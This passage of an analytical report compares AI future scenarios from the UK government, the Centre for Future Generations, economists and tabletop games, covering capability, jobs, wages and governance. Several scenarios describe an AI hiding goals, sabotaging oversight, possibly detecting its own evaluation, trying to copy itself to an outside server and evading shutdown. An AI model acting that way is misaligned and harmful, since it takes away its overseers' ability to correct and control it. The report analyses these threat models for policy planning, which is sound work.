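| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers combine several narrow systems into powerful agents, some of which pirate software and hijack other people's computers to finish their tasks. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, technically safe AI puts many people out of work. In the Wild West scenario, fraud and disinformation overwhelm the authorities. In the Knife's Edge scenario, a company releases something that looks like AGI. In AI Disappoints, the systems keep making mistakes, and investors move their money to fusion energy and quantum computing.

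Each scenario also lists turning points in 2025, which can now be compared with what happened. AI Disappoints depended on an "AI bust" that year, with a brief financial crisis, but outside funding for AI companies rose by more than 200 per cent, according to the Office's later report. The Wild West depended on authoritarian states starting to sell capable, competitively priced AI around the world, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheaply trained rival to the leading Western models in January 2025. These two results are of little help in predicting 2030, but turning points give a department something to watch for, which a description of the end state alone would not.

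### Leaving British policy out

The Office wrote both sets *policy-off*, meaning that the UK government does nothing new in any of the scenarios, so departments can use them to test policies. If a scenario already included a British licensing law for AI, a department could not use it to find out what difference such a law would make.

A department that wants to put legal safety duties on the companies that build the most advanced models could test the proposal against each of the five scenarios. It would ask what would help or hinder the proposal, whether people in 2030 would call it a success, who would gain or lose, and what would need to change now. In the Knife's Edge scenario, the duties would apply to the right company, because one big company controls the system that everyone is worried about. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, they would mostly fail to cover the source of the risk, since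 anyone can download a powerful model and alter it. They would do little in AI Disrupts the Workforce, where the AI works as intended and the harm is unemployment. In AI Disappoints, some companies stop calling their products AI because the label puts customers off, which makes the products harder to regulate.

After this exercise, the department might extend the duties to anyone who adapts a model. The Government Office for Science draws the same lesson about open models. It also looked for actions that would help in every scenario, and suggested reducing bias in AI, teaching people to use it safely, and cooperating internationally. These are sensible, but most departments would have supported them without reading any scenarios. The more useful results are the conflicts between goals, such as faster medical breakthroughs and giving regulators time to catch up.

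All five futures in the 2023 set are unpleasant because they are policy-off. The Office deliberately left out largely benign futures, since most of its experts thought a good outcome would need government action. It also admits that it is "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030. A reader who forgets that the scenarios assume no such action could easily mistake them for a gloomy forecast.

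The rule also applies only to Britain. Other governments can ban exports, nationalise companies and sign agreements, which sometimes makes the rule difficult to apply. In one of the 2026 scenarios, the EU and the "Five Eyes" countries share safety standards for the most capable AI. Britain is one of the Five Eyes, and it is hard to see how it could adopt a common standard without its government acting.

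### What 32 members of the public thought

The Office commissioned the research company Thinks to find out how people outside government would react to the 2023 scenarios. Thinks recruited 32 people in three places, who attended two workshops, one in person and one online. They discussed how much safety, capability, use and constraints on development mattered to them, then read about the five futures and discussed the question again.

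Participants agreed that safety came first, and they were willing to accept less capable AI to get it. They preferred AI Disappoints to all the Office's other scenarios. One participant explained that in this scenario "society is still here, and jobs are still here".

Participants expressed the most fear about The Knife's Edge. "There's a risk that it'd get smarter than you and can bypass security," said one, who did not think the risk worth taking. The group disagreed about how plausible this future was, but some thought it was quite plausible given how fast AI was advancing. The group found Unpredictable Advanced AI largely plausible and regarded heavy job losses as inevitable.

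The Government Office for Science acknowledges that the exercise had weaknesses. It involved only 32 people, who had less time to learn about AI than a full public consultation would have given them. The scenarios were also written to bring out risks, as the organisers repeatedly reminded participants, so a negative reaction was to be expected. But participants had already expressed more concern than excitement before they saw the scenarios, so the scenarios cannot fully explain their concern.

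### Six uncertainties and three speeds of progress

By 2026 the first set was becoming dated, so the Office revised it with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. *AI Scenarios 2030* keeps the five original uncertainties, renames some of them, and adds a sixth by separating the effect on jobs from the amount of AI people use. A company may, for example, use a great deal of AI and still keep all its staff.

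Each uncertainty has a scale from 1 to 5, whose ends are the limits of what the Office considers plausible by 2030. Even a 1 for capability therefore means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026. Whether a high score is desirable depends on the uncertainty. A 5 for security means AI mostly does what people intend, while a 5 for labour displacement means it replaces large numbers of workers.

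| 2026 scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the headings of the narratives. The chart descriptions differ slightly, and an annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access.

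Six uncertainties with five possible scores each would allow 15,625 combinations, too many to examine individually. Four of the five new scenarios are reworked versions of old ones, so the eliminations and votes of 2023 still shape the set. The Office added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities, and it comes closer than any other scenario in either set to a future that most people would like.

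The scenarios follow three trajectories. In the slowest, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. In the middle one, it matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In the fastest, it outperforms experts at nearly all of them. Progress continues until 2028 in both slow scenarios, so METR's finding in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before does not rule them out.

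Comparing scenarios can show a minister that the outcome depends on much more than AI's abilities, which a single story cannot do. The best example is the pair on the middle trajectory, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In both, AI has the same abilities and can do most of the work of a remote employee. In Augmented Growth, laws, customs and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, companies use AI to produce more, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, companies replace remote staff in large numbers from 2029, only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and most of the profits go abroad.

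*AI Scenarios 2030* does not estimate how likely its scenarios are. This keeps departments from planning only for the most likely one, but it gives them no way to decide how much effort each deserves. Some will presumably count scenarios instead. Because one of the five includes a takeoff, an official could easily conclude that the chance of a takeoff is about 20 per cent, although the Office never gave that number and chose the five for other reasons.

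### From a wildcard to the main set

The two sets treat loss of control very differently. In 2023 the Government Office for Science noted that many experts considered existential risk very unlikely, saw few plausible routes to it and wanted more attention given to the harms AI was already causing. The office listed superintelligence among ten "wildcards", radical outcomes it considered possible but not likely by 2030, and did not build a scenario around it.

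Each critical uncertainty has two wildcards. In one wildcard, hackers publicly release the leading company's models. In another, people have AI implanted in their bodies to improve their minds. In a third, AI systems share human values so closely that they start asking why people love their pets but farm other animals. In the superintelligence wildcard, an AI repeatedly improves itself until it surpasses all humans at every task. The Office says that experts dispute whether this could happen, especially by 2030, but that policymakers may want to consider it because its effects could be so large.

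A department is meant to use wildcards as shocks to a plan that seems to work. It imagines that the wildcard happens, then asks which scenarios have become more likely and what it would need to have ready. This is a reasonable way to handle an unlikely event, but the superintelligence wildcard is only three sentences long, while a main scenario comes with a history, an economy and a list of policy implications. A team asked to prepare for superintelligence would therefore have to invent nearly all the details itself.

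In the Knife's Edge scenario, an AGI-like system has passed all the agreed safety checks, but the evaluators cannot tell whether it is behaving well or has recognised that they are testing it. Some researchers fear that it could evade its guardrails, rewrite its own code and grow into a superintelligence that nobody controls. The scenario ends before anyone finds out. According to the Government Office for Science, it has the most potential for catastrophe of any scenario in the set. Some of the Office's experts thought such outcomes implausible by 2030, but others thought the scenario plausible enough to plan for.

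Three years later, something close to the superintelligence wildcard had become a main scenario. In the Take-Off future of *AI Scenarios 2030*, AI automates AI research, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A partnership between the US government and leading American companies controls the best systems. China is close behind, and the race is as tense as the Cold War. The developers of the leading system don't notice that it acquired goals during training that include resisting human control. It secretly sabotages work that might limit its freedom. A leaked memo suggests it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but the evidence looks isolated, the fixes appear to work, and nobody can read its reasoning well enough to check. By 2030 it controls critical systems, and people approve recommendations they struggle to understand.

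Most of this, including the memo, resembles AI 2027, but the two differ greatly in what follows. AI 2027 traces the consequences year by year until they end in extinction or a narrow escape. The British narrative stops in 2030, the year after the system arrives, and a short outlook covers the following decade. The outlook discusses economic growth, jobs, American control of access and the risk of conflict over supply chains before it turns to "devastating harms". It then explains in three sentences that AI systems could go to extremes to keep or gain power, perhaps by attacking infrastructure or persuading powerful people, and that in the most extreme case this could threaten humanity's existence.

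The order matters because the earlier parts of the outlook depend on the last one. They describe how the gains from growth might flow to the owners of computing power and how society might need a new social contract. This assumes that people could still debate taxes through the 2030s with a hostile system in charge of critical infrastructure, which is possible, but a reader would need some reason to expect it.

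In Open Frontier, which follows the slowest trajectory, operators also occasionally lose control of AI systems through misalignment, sabotage or a chain of failures among several agents. These rogue systems then coordinate large numbers of copies, gather resources, avoid shutdown and become more capable over time. This may be the more valuable passage for planning, because the loss of control it describes does not require superhuman AI. But it is only two sentences long, in a scenario mainly about open models and competition.

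The 2026 set also leaves out a takeoff that goes well and a future in which AI of roughly human ability is badly misaligned. Take-Off is the only scenario in the set with a capability score above 3, and it has the lowest security score. Both scenarios on the middle trajectory have secure AI. The 2023 set had more variety, since its two most capable futures scored 1 and 4 for safety.

The Office merged those two futures to make Take-Off and lowered the safety score to 1 to make misalignment clearer. This worked, but it removed the reader's uncertainty. In the Knife's Edge future, the reader, like a real government, knows as little as the evaluators do and has to decide what to do with a system that may or may not be safe. In Take-Off, the reader knows that the system is lying, and only the people in the story are in doubt.

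The Office's general findings also changed. In 2023 it listed larger versions of existing harms and possible new ones, but in 2026 it warned that without government intervention AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms".

### One department's use of the scenarios

The Office says that departments across the British government have used the 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies and that demand for them continues. *AI Scenarios 2030* documents only one case, in which the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the framework to its own field.

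The health team assumed that advanced AI would exist, rather than treating capability as uncertain, and asked how well the health and care system would deploy it, govern it and benefit from it. It chose the scenarios Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended each further into the future, and compared their effects on patients, staff, care services and equality. It also interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry about whether the scenarios were credible and what was missing, and used the answers to refine them.

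This is careful work, and it shows that a department can make a general scenario specific without starting again. But the department describes only its method and names no policy that it changed as a result. It also redefined the uncertainties. Security originally covered whether AI stays under human control, but the department changed it to whether governance can manage risks "without constraining competitiveness". A health department has good reason to leave rogue AI to others, but if every department adapts the set this way, none will address the most alarming part of Take-Off.

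### Ten endings from nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations began in a similar way and produced five scenarios with two endings each. Its team first listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI, then kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another and turned each into a yes-or-no question. Some of the questions are about technical progress, such as whether AI has made AI research at least three times as fast, and whether anybody knows how to keep an AI system aligned once people can no longer judge its work. Others ask whether one developer is at least a year ahead of all the others, and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including America, China and the EU, have agreed to binding limits on the most powerful models.

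The British Office gave job losses their own axis, but the Centre did not, because it considered them a consequence of how well AI can work alone. Unlike the Office, the Centre also let governments act within its scenarios. One of its nine questions is about a treaty, so readers can see what happens with and without one. However, this makes it harder for a government to use the scenarios to test a treaty of its own, since in some of them a treaty has already changed the world.

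The Centre for Future Generations used nine yes-or-no questions, which have 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. Like the British team, it compared small groups of answers instead of whole futures, and it explains several of its exclusions. It dropped futures in which AI has not sped up AI research and nobody has solved alignment, reasoning that misalignment matters less when AI is less capable. This removed 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. It also dropped futures with an arms race but no automated research, because it thought governments would not treat AI as a national emergency until AI was improving itself. That second group also contains 128 combinations, but half had already been removed, so these two exclusions leave 320.

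Another exclusion combines three answers. It rules out futures with no treaty in which one developer is a year ahead of everybody while America is less than a year ahead of China, which removes 40 more combinations. Read literally, it also removes a future in which the front-runner is Chinese, because America would then be less than a year ahead. In the last example, the Centre excluded futures in which anyone can download powerful models but nobody misuses them on a large scale, leaving 210 combinations.

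The Centre left out harmless open models because futures with misuse matter more to policymakers and because it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. It did not think harmless open models were unlikely. Morphological analysis can therefore exclude possible futures as well as impossible ones. Its main benefit is that users record which futures they left out, so outsiders can find those decisions and argue with them.

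Some of these exclusions are debatable. The first rules out loss of control in every future where AI has not started to speed up its own development. The British Office disagrees, at least implicitly, since it includes rogue systems in Open Frontier, a scenario on its slowest trajectory. Open Frontier also has cyberwarfare between states and a world split into American and Chinese camps, without fully automated AI research.

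The Centre grouped the few hundred remaining combinations into about ten typical futures by discussing which differences would matter to a decision, since no rule of logic could reduce them to a readable set. It then wrote the futures out year by year. Those that began alike share their early years and divide at some event, so the ten stories became five scenarios with two endings each.

| Scenario | Yearly growth of the largest training run | The two endings |
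|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 times | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem |
| Big AI | 3 times | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail |
| Diplomacy | 3.25 times | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause |
| Arms Race | 3.25 times | Hot War; a long standoff without direct war |
| Take-off | 3.5 times | Loss of Control; advanced AI spread among many developers and countries |

In both endings of Plateau, for example, a company completes a very large training run in 2027. In A Bright Winter, the results disappoint, and nobody trains another model on that scale the following year. In Decentralised Mayhem, the results are better at first, but cyberattacks then disrupt progress. The pivotal event in Diplomacy is a serious AI incident called the Nova Breach, after which the world either develops AI cautiously or slips back into competition.

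Unlike either British set, the Centre's set gives loss of control its own ending. In Loss of Control, AI systems try to consolidate their power in 2031 and 2032, and their efforts push the largest training runs above the previous trend. The British outlook only mentions that loss of control could happen. Readers can also compare this ending with another that follows from the same takeoff. But it is only one of ten endings, and the Centre doesn't assign likelihoods either. It considered doing so, but preferred that policymakers study each path rather than argue about which was most probable.

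The Centre tracks two quantities in every scenario: the computing power behind the year's largest training run, and the score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. Small differences between the growth rates for computing power in the table compound, so 2.5 times a year comes to about 244-fold growth over six years and 3.5 times a year to about 1,840-fold. The Centre then slows the growth in every scenario to allow for shortages of electricity, chips and data, and slows it most in Plateau. On RE-Bench, a strong human solution earns 1, and the best AI system scored 0.75 in 2024. The score levels off just below 1.7 in most of the fast scenarios and exceeds the test's theoretical maximum of 2 only in Take-off.

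The Centre chose these numbers to fit the stories, although they look like the output of a model. They make the scenarios easier to compare, but they are not evidence that any of them will happen. The Centre says that the differences between the curves matter more than any point on them.

Twenty outside experts commented on the Centre's drafts between September 2024 and April 2025. The Centre invited people from universities, civil society and government and avoided anyone employed by the industry, whereas the reviewers of the 2026 British set included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. The Arms Race scenario originally led to open conflict, but the Centre's reviewers pointed out that the two powers might instead settle into a long and careful rivalry. The Centre thought both outcomes were plausible and kept them.

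Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the Centre's twenty experts, and the Centre used the computing forecasts from AI 2027 as an upper limit for its own. Two of its other experts, Hamish Hobbs and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, later advised on or reviewed the UK government's 2026 scenarios. The three groups are therefore partly repeating one another when they describe a takeoff driven by automated research and a race with China, so their agreement is weaker evidence for any of their scenarios than it seems.

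The Centre for Future Generations is unusually open about the limits of its method, which it does not offer as a standard for others to copy. It accepts that people with other views would rule out different combinations, that grouping the combinations lost some finer distinctions, and that its panel lacked some perspectives because busy experts dropped out or never joined. Its greatest difficulty was keeping the scenarios current, because a month or two of progress in AI can change a scenario substantially. The Centre stopped updating its set in April 2025. The time horizon of leading models on software tasks, at a 50 per cent success rate, rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, ten months after the Centre's last update.

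## Scenarios about the economy

The British government's scenarios score job losses from 1 to 5, but they barely explain how one lost job leads to another or why wages might fall even as the economy grows. Economists and investors have tried to work this out in their own scenarios. Nearly all of these assume that AI does what its owners want.

### Threshold 2030

In October 2024, Convergence Analysis and the forecasting website Metaculus brought experts to Boston for two days to consider what AI might do to the economy by 2030. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, paid the conference's $77,000 cost. *Conference Report* (Cheng, Bullock et al., 2025) counts 30 participants, while Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* counts 25. The participants were economists, AI policy experts and professional forecasters, from organisations such as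 OpenAI, Google, the OECD, the UN and MIT.

The organisers gave participants three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the first, AI is a better version of the chatbots of 2024 and still waits for instructions. In the second, it beats people at 95 per cent of well-defined tasks but is worse at combining them and at dealing with people, so it needs supervision. In the third, it matches or beats people at all cognitive work and can step into almost any job. Participants had to put aside their own views about how fast AI would improve and reason from each description, so an economist who thought the third absurd could still predict its effect on wages.

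On the first day, the participants wrote more than 100 pages about life in these futures. On the second, they formed five groups and drew diagrams of cause and effect. One group linked the length of clinical trials to the regulation of AI drug testing, and that regulation to productivity across the economy. The others studied how quickly AI spreads, income inequality, developing countries and quality of life. RAND has explored economic disruption through role-playing games, but participants at Threshold 2030 did not play governments or companies.

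In the scenarios, the weakest AI causes modest unemployment and lower pay in creative industries. The strongest causes unemployment of up to 40 per cent, and governments respond with a basic income for everyone. The scenario writers forecast much smaller changes for 2030. They expected 9 per cent fewer programmers than in 2024, 6 per cent more physicians, a moderate rise in global unemployment and almost no change in the *labour share*, the part of national income that goes to workers.

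Cheng and colleagues attribute this gap to participants believing that companies would be slow to adopt AI. But the two exercises also involved different questions, because the forecasts did not assume any of the three scenarios. Suppose a participant gives the strongest AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, and expects 40 per cent unemployment if it does and 5 per cent otherwise. Her average forecast is 8.5 per cent and her median is close to 5, so she would submit a low number even though she expects very high unemployment if the strongest AI arrives.

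Participants broadly agreed that AI would concentrate wealth among technology companies and other owners of capital, and that it would affect some countries and industries much more than others. They disagreed about the labour share. Some argued that it could rise by 2030, because AI would make workers more productive and goods cheaper. Others replied that AI was already moving from helping workers to replacing them, for instance in call centres. By the end, more participants expected the share to stay fairly stable, partly because the internet had not changed it much. This precedent is reassuring about the first scenario but not about the third, since the internet could not do the new jobs it created. The summary does not separate the economists' answers from those of other participants.

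Cheng and colleagues mention no instruction to set aside catastrophic risk or loss of control. The organisers asked participants to suspend only their beliefs about AI's capabilities. But the questions were about wages, prices and growth, which left out most catastrophes. Some participants raised them anyway. The group on quality of life listed autonomous weapons and social manipulation, and the participants' own suggestions for forecasting questions included misalignment, though none of the five questions they considered most important was about misalignment. The organisers can hardly have overlooked the subject, since Convergence Analysis exists largely to reduce existential risk. Their third scenario rules out loss of control from the start, because an AI that can be a "drop-in" replacement for an employee presumably does what the employer asks.

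### When automation raises wages and when it destroys them

Seven months before the conference, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) had put part of this argument into equations. The paper divides human work into very small tasks and ranks them by complexity, meaning roughly the computing power a machine needs to do them. Walking over rough ground is easy for people but ranks high, because it takes a machine far more computing power than adding up a column of numbers. In the model, machines can do every task below a certain point in the ranking, and that point moves up as computing improves. The economy needs all the tasks, so plenty of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another.

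Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital (which includes AI) and L the amount of labour. One unit of either does the same amount of work on a task that machines can do. A unit of labour earns more than a unit of capital as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ).

To see why, suppose there are 10 units of capital and 1 of labour. If machines can do half the tasks, people do the other half. Each human task then gets 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 units of labour, while each automated task gets 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 units of capital. The human tasks limit total output, so employers pay well for them. When machines can do 10 of every 11 tasks, each human task gets 11 units of labour and each automated task gets 11 units of capital. Labour is no longer scarce, and beyond this point some people have to compete with machines and accept pay no higher than the cost of using a machine for the same work.

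Korinek and Suh work through this case with tasks that depend strongly on one another. Their equations give the following values if the wage before any automation is 1:

| Share of tasks automated | Total output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 per cent | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80 per cent | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 83 per cent | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| 90 per cent | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91 per cent (10 in 11) | 11.0 | 1.0 |

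Wages rise almost sevenfold, then fall by about 85 per cent while automation advances by only eight percentage points. Someone tracking only wages would have seen only good news until just before the fall.

The example keeps the amount of capital fixed. In practice, a richer economy builds more machines, which makes labour scarce again, so the outcome depends on whether automation or investment proceeds faster. If the ranking of tasks has an upper end, machines eventually become able to do even the highest-ranked tasks, and wages drop to what a machine earns, however much people save and invest.

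If the ranking has no upper end, wage growth depends on the speed of automation. With the paper's numbers, capital can grow by 18 per cent a year in the long run. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 per cent a year, wages grow by about 2 per cent. Faster automation raises wage growth until the share shrinks by 9 per cent a year, then starts to lower it. At 16 per cent, wages grow by only 4 per cent a year, and above 18 per cent they collapse.

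Nobody knows whether the ranking has an upper end. The human brain's finite computing capacity suggests that there is one. But society may refuse to automate some tasks, such as those of judges and priests, which would have much the same effect as a ranking with no upper end. Korinek and Suh simulate four possibilities. Their dates for AGI come from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that it might be 5 to 20 years away.

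| Scenario | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No upper end, slow automation | Output and wages both grow by roughly 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines reach the upper end in 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines reach it in 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

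In both AGI scenarios, the economy eventually grows by 18 per cent a year, doubling about every four years. Wages fall to roughly a third of their starting level and stay there.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall even when the ranking has no upper end. If AI also automates research, technology may improve so quickly that wages rise again after the collapse. Korinek and Suh think both forces are likely but do not try to combine them, so the model gives no firm answer about long-run wages. It is more useful for showing which facts would determine them.

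In the model, AI is capital that a company rents and assigns to a task, like a lathe or a warehouse. It has no goals of its own, so the question of whether people control it does not arise. Existential risk comes up only in the review of earlier research. The main model also has a single typical household that owns all the capital, so this household loses most of its wages but receives all the income from the machines. A family with no savings would lose wages without receiving that income.

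Korinek has since helped write a second set of scenarios, at Anthropic's research institute. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, covers only the years to 2030 and allows for the time it takes an office worker to find a different kind of job. It assigns no probabilities to the scenarios. By 2030, AI has raised GDP by 1.6 per cent in the modest scenario, 8.3 per cent in the substantial one and 32 per cent in the extreme one. The researchers also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI. When they put the median answers into their economic model, the result was close to the substantial scenario.

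In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, but wages in all other jobs, such as building and electrical work, are 34 per cent higher. Wages in those other jobs are higher because the model assumes no rapid progress in robotics, which is also the main reason it stops in 2030. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out catastrophic risks and financial crises. They also leave out the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less, causing other people to lose theirs.

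### A memo from June 2028

That last possibility had alarmed investors earlier in the year. On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay based on an idea from its co-author Alap Shah. Most of it is a fictional memo to investors, dated 30 June 2028, that looks back on the previous two years. By the date of the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent, and the S&P 500 share index is 38 per cent below its October 2026 peak.

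Citrini Research's memo *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) opens by describing itself as "a scenario, not a prediction", but its form weakens that disclaimer. The narrator recounts the events as if they had already happened, using invented headlines about real companies, credited to real news agencies. Readers may be less likely to question a lender's default when it is reported as fact than when it is presented as a possibility.

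The crisis begins in software. AI makes it easy for companies to write their own programs, so they demand discounts from their software suppliers. The suppliers lay off staff and spend the savings on AI. Their customers are also laying off staff, so they cancel software licences, which they buy per employee. AI agents then start to shop on behalf of consumers. They compare every price and do not buy out of habit, which ruins businesses such as delivery apps and insurers that relied on customers being too busy to look elsewhere.

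People who lose good jobs take worse ones. In the memo, a product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and thousands like her push down the pay of the drivers already there. Spending also falls, because the top tenth of earners account for more than half of it. Citrini Research estimates that a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment cuts non-essential spending by 3 to 4 per cent. Companies that sell less then buy more AI to protect their profits, and the cycle starts again.

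By 2027 the damage has spread to finance. Software companies default on loans from private lenders, and life insurers hold many of these loans. In 2028 investors begin to doubt the $13 trillion mortgage market, because even careful borrowers had counted on keeping their salaries for thirty years.

A recession would normally slow spending on new technology. In the memo, companies spend more on AI anyway because it replaces a larger expense, staff. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, while its total costs have fallen by $15 million.

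This example also shows the weakest step in the argument. Half of the $30 million that the staff lost goes to AI suppliers, who spend it on chips, electricity and construction, and the other half becomes profit or lower prices. Total demand falls only if the people who receive the money spend much less of it than the staff did, and if neither investment nor the government makes up the difference. That could happen, since rich people save a larger share of their income, but the memo, which calls the missing money "Ghost GDP", asserts it without adding up the amounts.

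The market reaction made the essay famous. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article in Fortune, says the essay "gripped Wall Street". According to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), that week's dip in share prices "may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Bloomberg's caution is justified, because investors had been nervous about AI for a year and had sold shares over other fears, including cheap Chinese competition and an AI bubble. If the essay did move prices, it is a small example of a scenario affecting what it describes.

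Several economists and financial firms responded within days. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal arguing, in Fortune's summary, that the real crisis was ignorance of basic macroeconomics. *The Convergence Problem*, a later essay, collects other reactions. Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's radio broadcast of *The War of the Worlds*, Noah Smith called the memo "just a scary story", and Mike Konczal used formal economic models to examine how the gains would be distributed. Konczal's kind of reply is the most useful, because calling a scenario a story does not identify which step in its reasoning fails.

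Another critic, Bloch (2026), responded in *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM* with a memo that has the same title and date as Citrini's, but in which unemployment is 3.1 per cent. He grants that Citrini's version is internally consistent, but says it rests on assumptions about technology and jobs that have failed every test for two centuries. Citrini had expected this objection and replies that every new job in those two centuries needed a person to do it, while AI can learn the new jobs as well. The two memos disagree about whether there will always be enough tasks that only people can do, which is roughly what separates the scenarios of Korinek and Suh. Writing the scenarios out in detail did not help to settle this, since both are coherent.

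### What still holds if AI is not under control

In Citrini's memo, the best AI agents are much smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2028, but they cost $200 a month and have no goals of their own. Only humans rebel, by blockading the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI.

It is reasonable to assume that people can control weaker AI, such as that in the first Threshold scenario, and the assumption lets economists study one problem at a time. Scenarios that make this assumption show that AI could do serious harm while working as intended. In the memo, the labour share falls from 56 to 46 per cent in four years, and federal revenue comes in 12 per cent below projections because the American government raises most of its money by taxing people's pay. A finance ministry could run this calculation on its own budget without taking a view on whether AI will ever disobey.

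Wages would probably fall even without the assumption that people control the machines, because human labour is no longer scarce once machines can do every task. The hopeful conclusions, however, depend on that assumption. Korinek and Suh's typical household gets rich because it owns the machines, and ownership is worth nothing if the owners cannot control them. A basic income, or the tax on AI computing that politicians debate in the memo, needs a government that can still collect the money.

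Deliberately slowing automation also depends on control of AI systems. Korinek and Suh calculate that a planner who started slowing it in year 14 of the baseline AGI scenario could keep wages growing, but the economy would eventually produce only a small fraction of what it could. AI systems would have to stay within that limit for decades while being capable of doing nearly everything. Even the low wage at the end of the AGI scenarios depends on control, because it assumes that somebody still wants to hire people and that workers can still buy food and land with their wages.

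Economic change could also end human control. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose their influence without any AI plotting against them, as machines outcompete them as workers, decision-makers and even companions. A government that gets most of its revenue from workers has to keep them reasonably content, but it would have less need to if that revenue came from data centres. If that is right, economists can safely assume that humans stay in control only in scenarios where AI replaces a modest share of human work, yet they rely on that assumption most in their most extreme scenarios.

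## Role-playing games about advanced AI

In a tabletop exercise, players decide what governments, companies and AI systems do, whereas in most of the scenarios described so far, a few writers made all those decisions. The AI Futures Project drew on such games to write *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, but other groups treat the games as research in their own right. Two of these groups, RAND and the designers of Intelligence Rising, have published accounts of many games.

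### How a game produces a scenario

The designers write an opening situation and a set of rules, then give each player or team a role with its own aims. The players act in turns, usually without seeing everything the others do. They can attempt almost anything they can describe, so a facilitator rules on whether it works and in effect plays the rest of the world, including voters, courts and markets. The resulting sequence of decisions and rulings is the scenario. In a debrief, the players discuss what they did and what they would now do differently.

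*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) places tabletop exercises between two other kinds of game. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, players only answer questions about a situation, and their answers don't change it. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to prepare. A tabletop exercise is short enough for busy people to attend but long enough for them to face the consequences of a bad decision.

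### One turn of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising began in 2017 as a free-form exercise, and its designers added most of the rules at workshops in Oxford in 2019 and 2020. A typical game has 8 to 12 players in four teams: the American government, the Chinese government and a technology company from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team gets two "policy actions", which can be anything it can describe. It also chooses which AI research to pursue from a chart where each advance unlocks the next. Scores track each team's budget and its military, cyber and soft power. Another score, which starts at 7 out of 10, tracks global stability.

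In an invented turn, the teams first negotiate, and Alphabet promises both governments that it will not build stronger AI until safety research catches up. The American team then uses one action to ban chip exports to China and the other to admit more foreign AI researchers. Alphabet announces a safety project but secretly puts most of its research into the AI it promised not to build. The Chinese team secretly orders its hackers to break into Alphabet, and Tencent recruits researchers.

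All four teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves them together. The export ban slows Chinese research and lowers global stability to 6. The facilitator compares China's cyber power with Alphabet's and rolls a die to decide whether the hackers succeed. The attack works, so the facilitator privately tells the Chinese team what it has stolen and that Alphabet is lying, while the American team starts the next turn still trusting Alphabet.

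The American players decide what to do without knowing about the lie, whereas a lone author writing the same story would know about it while deciding how the deceived government behaves. The limit of two actions also forces players to make choices that an author might avoid, since a government that uses one action on unemployment and one on Taiwan has none left for AI safety.

Near the end, a team may reach transformative AI and have to decide whether to deploy it. If the team deploys it, the facilitator usually rolls a die to find out whether the AI is safe. Several teams often deploy on the last turn, each with its own roll, and the story ends badly if any roll fails. If each team had a 70 per cent chance of success (an invented figure), the chance of a good ending would fall to 49 per cent with two teams and 34 per cent with three.

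### What happened in 43 games

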